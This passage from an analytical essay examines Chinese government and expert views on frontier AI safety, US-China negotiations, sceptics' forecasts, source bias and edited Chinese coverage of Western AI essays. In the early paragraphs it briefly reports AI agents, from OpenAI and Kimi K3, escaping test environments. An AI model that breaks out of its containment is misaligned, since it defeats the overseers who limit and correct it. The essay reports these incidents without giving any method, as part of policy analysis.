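Officials in Zhejiang province later reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of the company's employees reportedly gave up their passports. These measures protect secrets but would not help stop a dangerous model.

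Chinese capability cannot have been the original cause of official interest in frontier risk, because the Bletchley Declaration, the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety, TC260's first framework and the companies' pledge all came before R1, when Chinese leaders still thought they were catching up. Capability better explains why concern grew after R1. In March 2025 Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said AI could be like "opening Pandora's box", and the Politburo held its session on AI the following month. The 2026 framework draws on reports of real incidents. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes the framework's warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

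But Chinese officials often worried about American models. In his September essay, Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test a month before Kimi K3 did. The explanation is more convincing if it covers stronger models from any country, not just China.

Stronger Chinese models have also raised companies' ambitions. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A company that thinks this way may build more capable models without doing much more safety research. By December 2026, though, Thorbecke thought it was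 becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

Chinese officials would probably have taken up the subject by 2026 without the community's help, since AI agents were by then breaking out of test environments. The community helped by having the concepts ready earlier. Chinese scientists had already signed the Beijing red lines when TC260 wrote its first framework in 2024.

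### Would Beijing negotiate in good faith?

Changes in China's domestic policy language may not lead it to show restraint abroad. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire wrote before the Beijing summit of May 2026, makes the most thorough case against expecting such restraint. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the US National Security Council under Joe Biden.

McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon. But he thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States, which he put eight months ahead, and so treats safety talks as a way to get access to technology. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

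Second, McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on AI the way Chinese military strategists see arms control. They have described it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing in nuclear negotiations before that crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of it. Finally, he argues that nobody could verify an agreement on AI and that China would be unlikely to keep one.

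McGuire wants talks to cover only safety and to be paired with much tighter export controls. He thinks that if the American lead grew to eighteen months or two years, Beijing would fear American AI enough to want limits on it. Lee is also doubtful, because China's frontier-risk community has much less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries, and public Chinese military doctrine shows little sign of a group that favours restraint.

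Singer and Sheehan agree with McGuire that the Chinese delegation in Geneva had other priorities and that the talks stalled. Later events fit McGuire's view less clearly. McGuire thought nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which the United States and China would both give up the advantages of AI. If Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, they have since agreed to keep humans involved in other major military decisions. They also set up a channel for AI incidents without a missile crisis forcing them to. However, none of these agreements stops China from closing the gap with the United States, so McGuire's central prediction, that Beijing will refuse limits of that kind, has held so far.

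China's refusal to accept limits on AI development doesn't clearly show bad faith, since the United States hasn't accepted them either. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

Chinese policy since 2022 also suggests that McGuire's remedy could backfire. When Chinese leaders last felt behind, they eased the rules on generative AI. Further pressure could lead them to ease rules again and weaken the experts who want stricter ones. McGuire could answer that the gap in 2022 still looked possible to close, but a two-year gap might not. No one has tested either prediction on frontier safety.

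*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) disputes the view that China has rejected a slowdown outright. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The Foreign Ministry dismissed his essay as "fearmongering" and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks focused on what he said about China and barely addressed the idea of a slowdown.

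A Global Times report gives this reading some support. Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, a Chinese news site carried the report, which said three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report, translated by Cowhig (2026), relayed their warning without treating it as a plot against China.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that many people outside government doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, but they distinguish these doubts from rejection of the plan. In private conversations, some influential policy experts told them that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. These remarks may well be sincere, but readers can't check them or judge how much influence the speakers have.

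*Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a two-week visit, objects to Americans using "but China" to end arguments about safety rules. The objection is fair for rules worth having whatever China does, but it doesn't address McGuire's argument about limits that only work if both countries keep them.

### What became of the doubts of 2023

Some people who knew the Chinese field were even more dismissive in spring 2023, after the CAC published its draft rules for chatbots. They thought the rules were meant to protect social stability, and that foreigners were misreading them as a sign of interest in a disarmament treaty. In their view, China wanted to win the AI race and was doing hardly any technical work on alignment. They also thought another five years of organising would probably do no more to build a field than the previous five had.

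They were right about the draft rules, which dealt with content and were unrelated to a treaty. They have also been right so far that Beijing would not accept a pause that left it behind. But their five-year forecast about the field proved wrong well before the period ended. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI's surveys showed established research groups publishing steadily on frontier safety.

The same sceptics doubted that any scientist would raise such fringe worries with a friend in the Politburo. This was already questionable in 2023, since Gao Wen had led a Politburo session and warned of catastrophe in print. Zheng Nanning did much the same in 2025. The sceptics also thought well-paid research jobs would do more than speeches to build a Chinese field. The evidence for this is mixed, because much of the later growth did come from established scientists, but public funding stayed modest.

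### Closed decisions and close witnesses

Researchers have to infer motives from final texts, the order of signatures and what insiders choose to tell them, because outsiders cannot read the drafts of Xi's speeches or the exchanges between ministries that precede a rule. Public silence is just as hard to interpret if, as Wang argues, it comes from political control.

Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Interviews are probably the only way to learn how CnAISDA came about. But the people who built it have reason to emphasise their own role, and officials who ignored them are less likely to have given interviews.

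Many of the best-informed writers on this community also take part in its work. Singer convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts. Concordia AI organises conferences and sits on TC260's working group, and outsiders rely on its newsletter and its counts of papers. Its staff also explain the field to foreign audiences, as Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse did in the podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*. China Media Project found that two scientists who had written a paper with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the CAC's content standards. These ties don't make their work wrong, but agreement among reports from the same circle is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

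The sceptics also have commitments. McGuire favours tighter export controls, and the case for them is stronger if China would not negotiate in good faith. Lee's organisation is devoted to technological competition.

### Western essays with passages removed

Chinese readers often see an edited version of the Western debate. A study published by AI Frontiers in May 2026 examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four American works about advanced AI. Oliver Guest, one of Singer's co-authors, supervised it.

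| Work | Main subject | Chinese coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | An American crash programme to stay ahead | 13 sources |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 sources |
| "AI 2027" | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 sources |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Amodei on the dangers of powerful AI | More than 20 sources |

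The last two works each probably reached over a million readers. Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the arguments, and many summarised them seriously. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, and only 18% of those covering Amodei's essay did, although it is central to all four works.

Some of the changes were small. One translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities", and a timeline of "AI 2027" left out everything about China. The financial news service Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but removed the paragraph that named the Party as a threat. The originals were freely available in China, so AI Frontiers thinks editors and writers probably made these cuts without state instructions. Some may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

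These cuts may have helped the ideas spread. A Chinese engineer could read Amodei on loss of control without also reading a demand to contain China, which would have made the warning easier to accept. The cuts also make the coverage a poor guide to how Chinese readers would judge the full argument. In May AI Frontiers saw no coherent state-led account of transformative AI, but by mid-September state media were calling Amodei's new essay a Cold War script. View counts don't show whether any official read the earlier summaries, or whether the people who did were persuaded.
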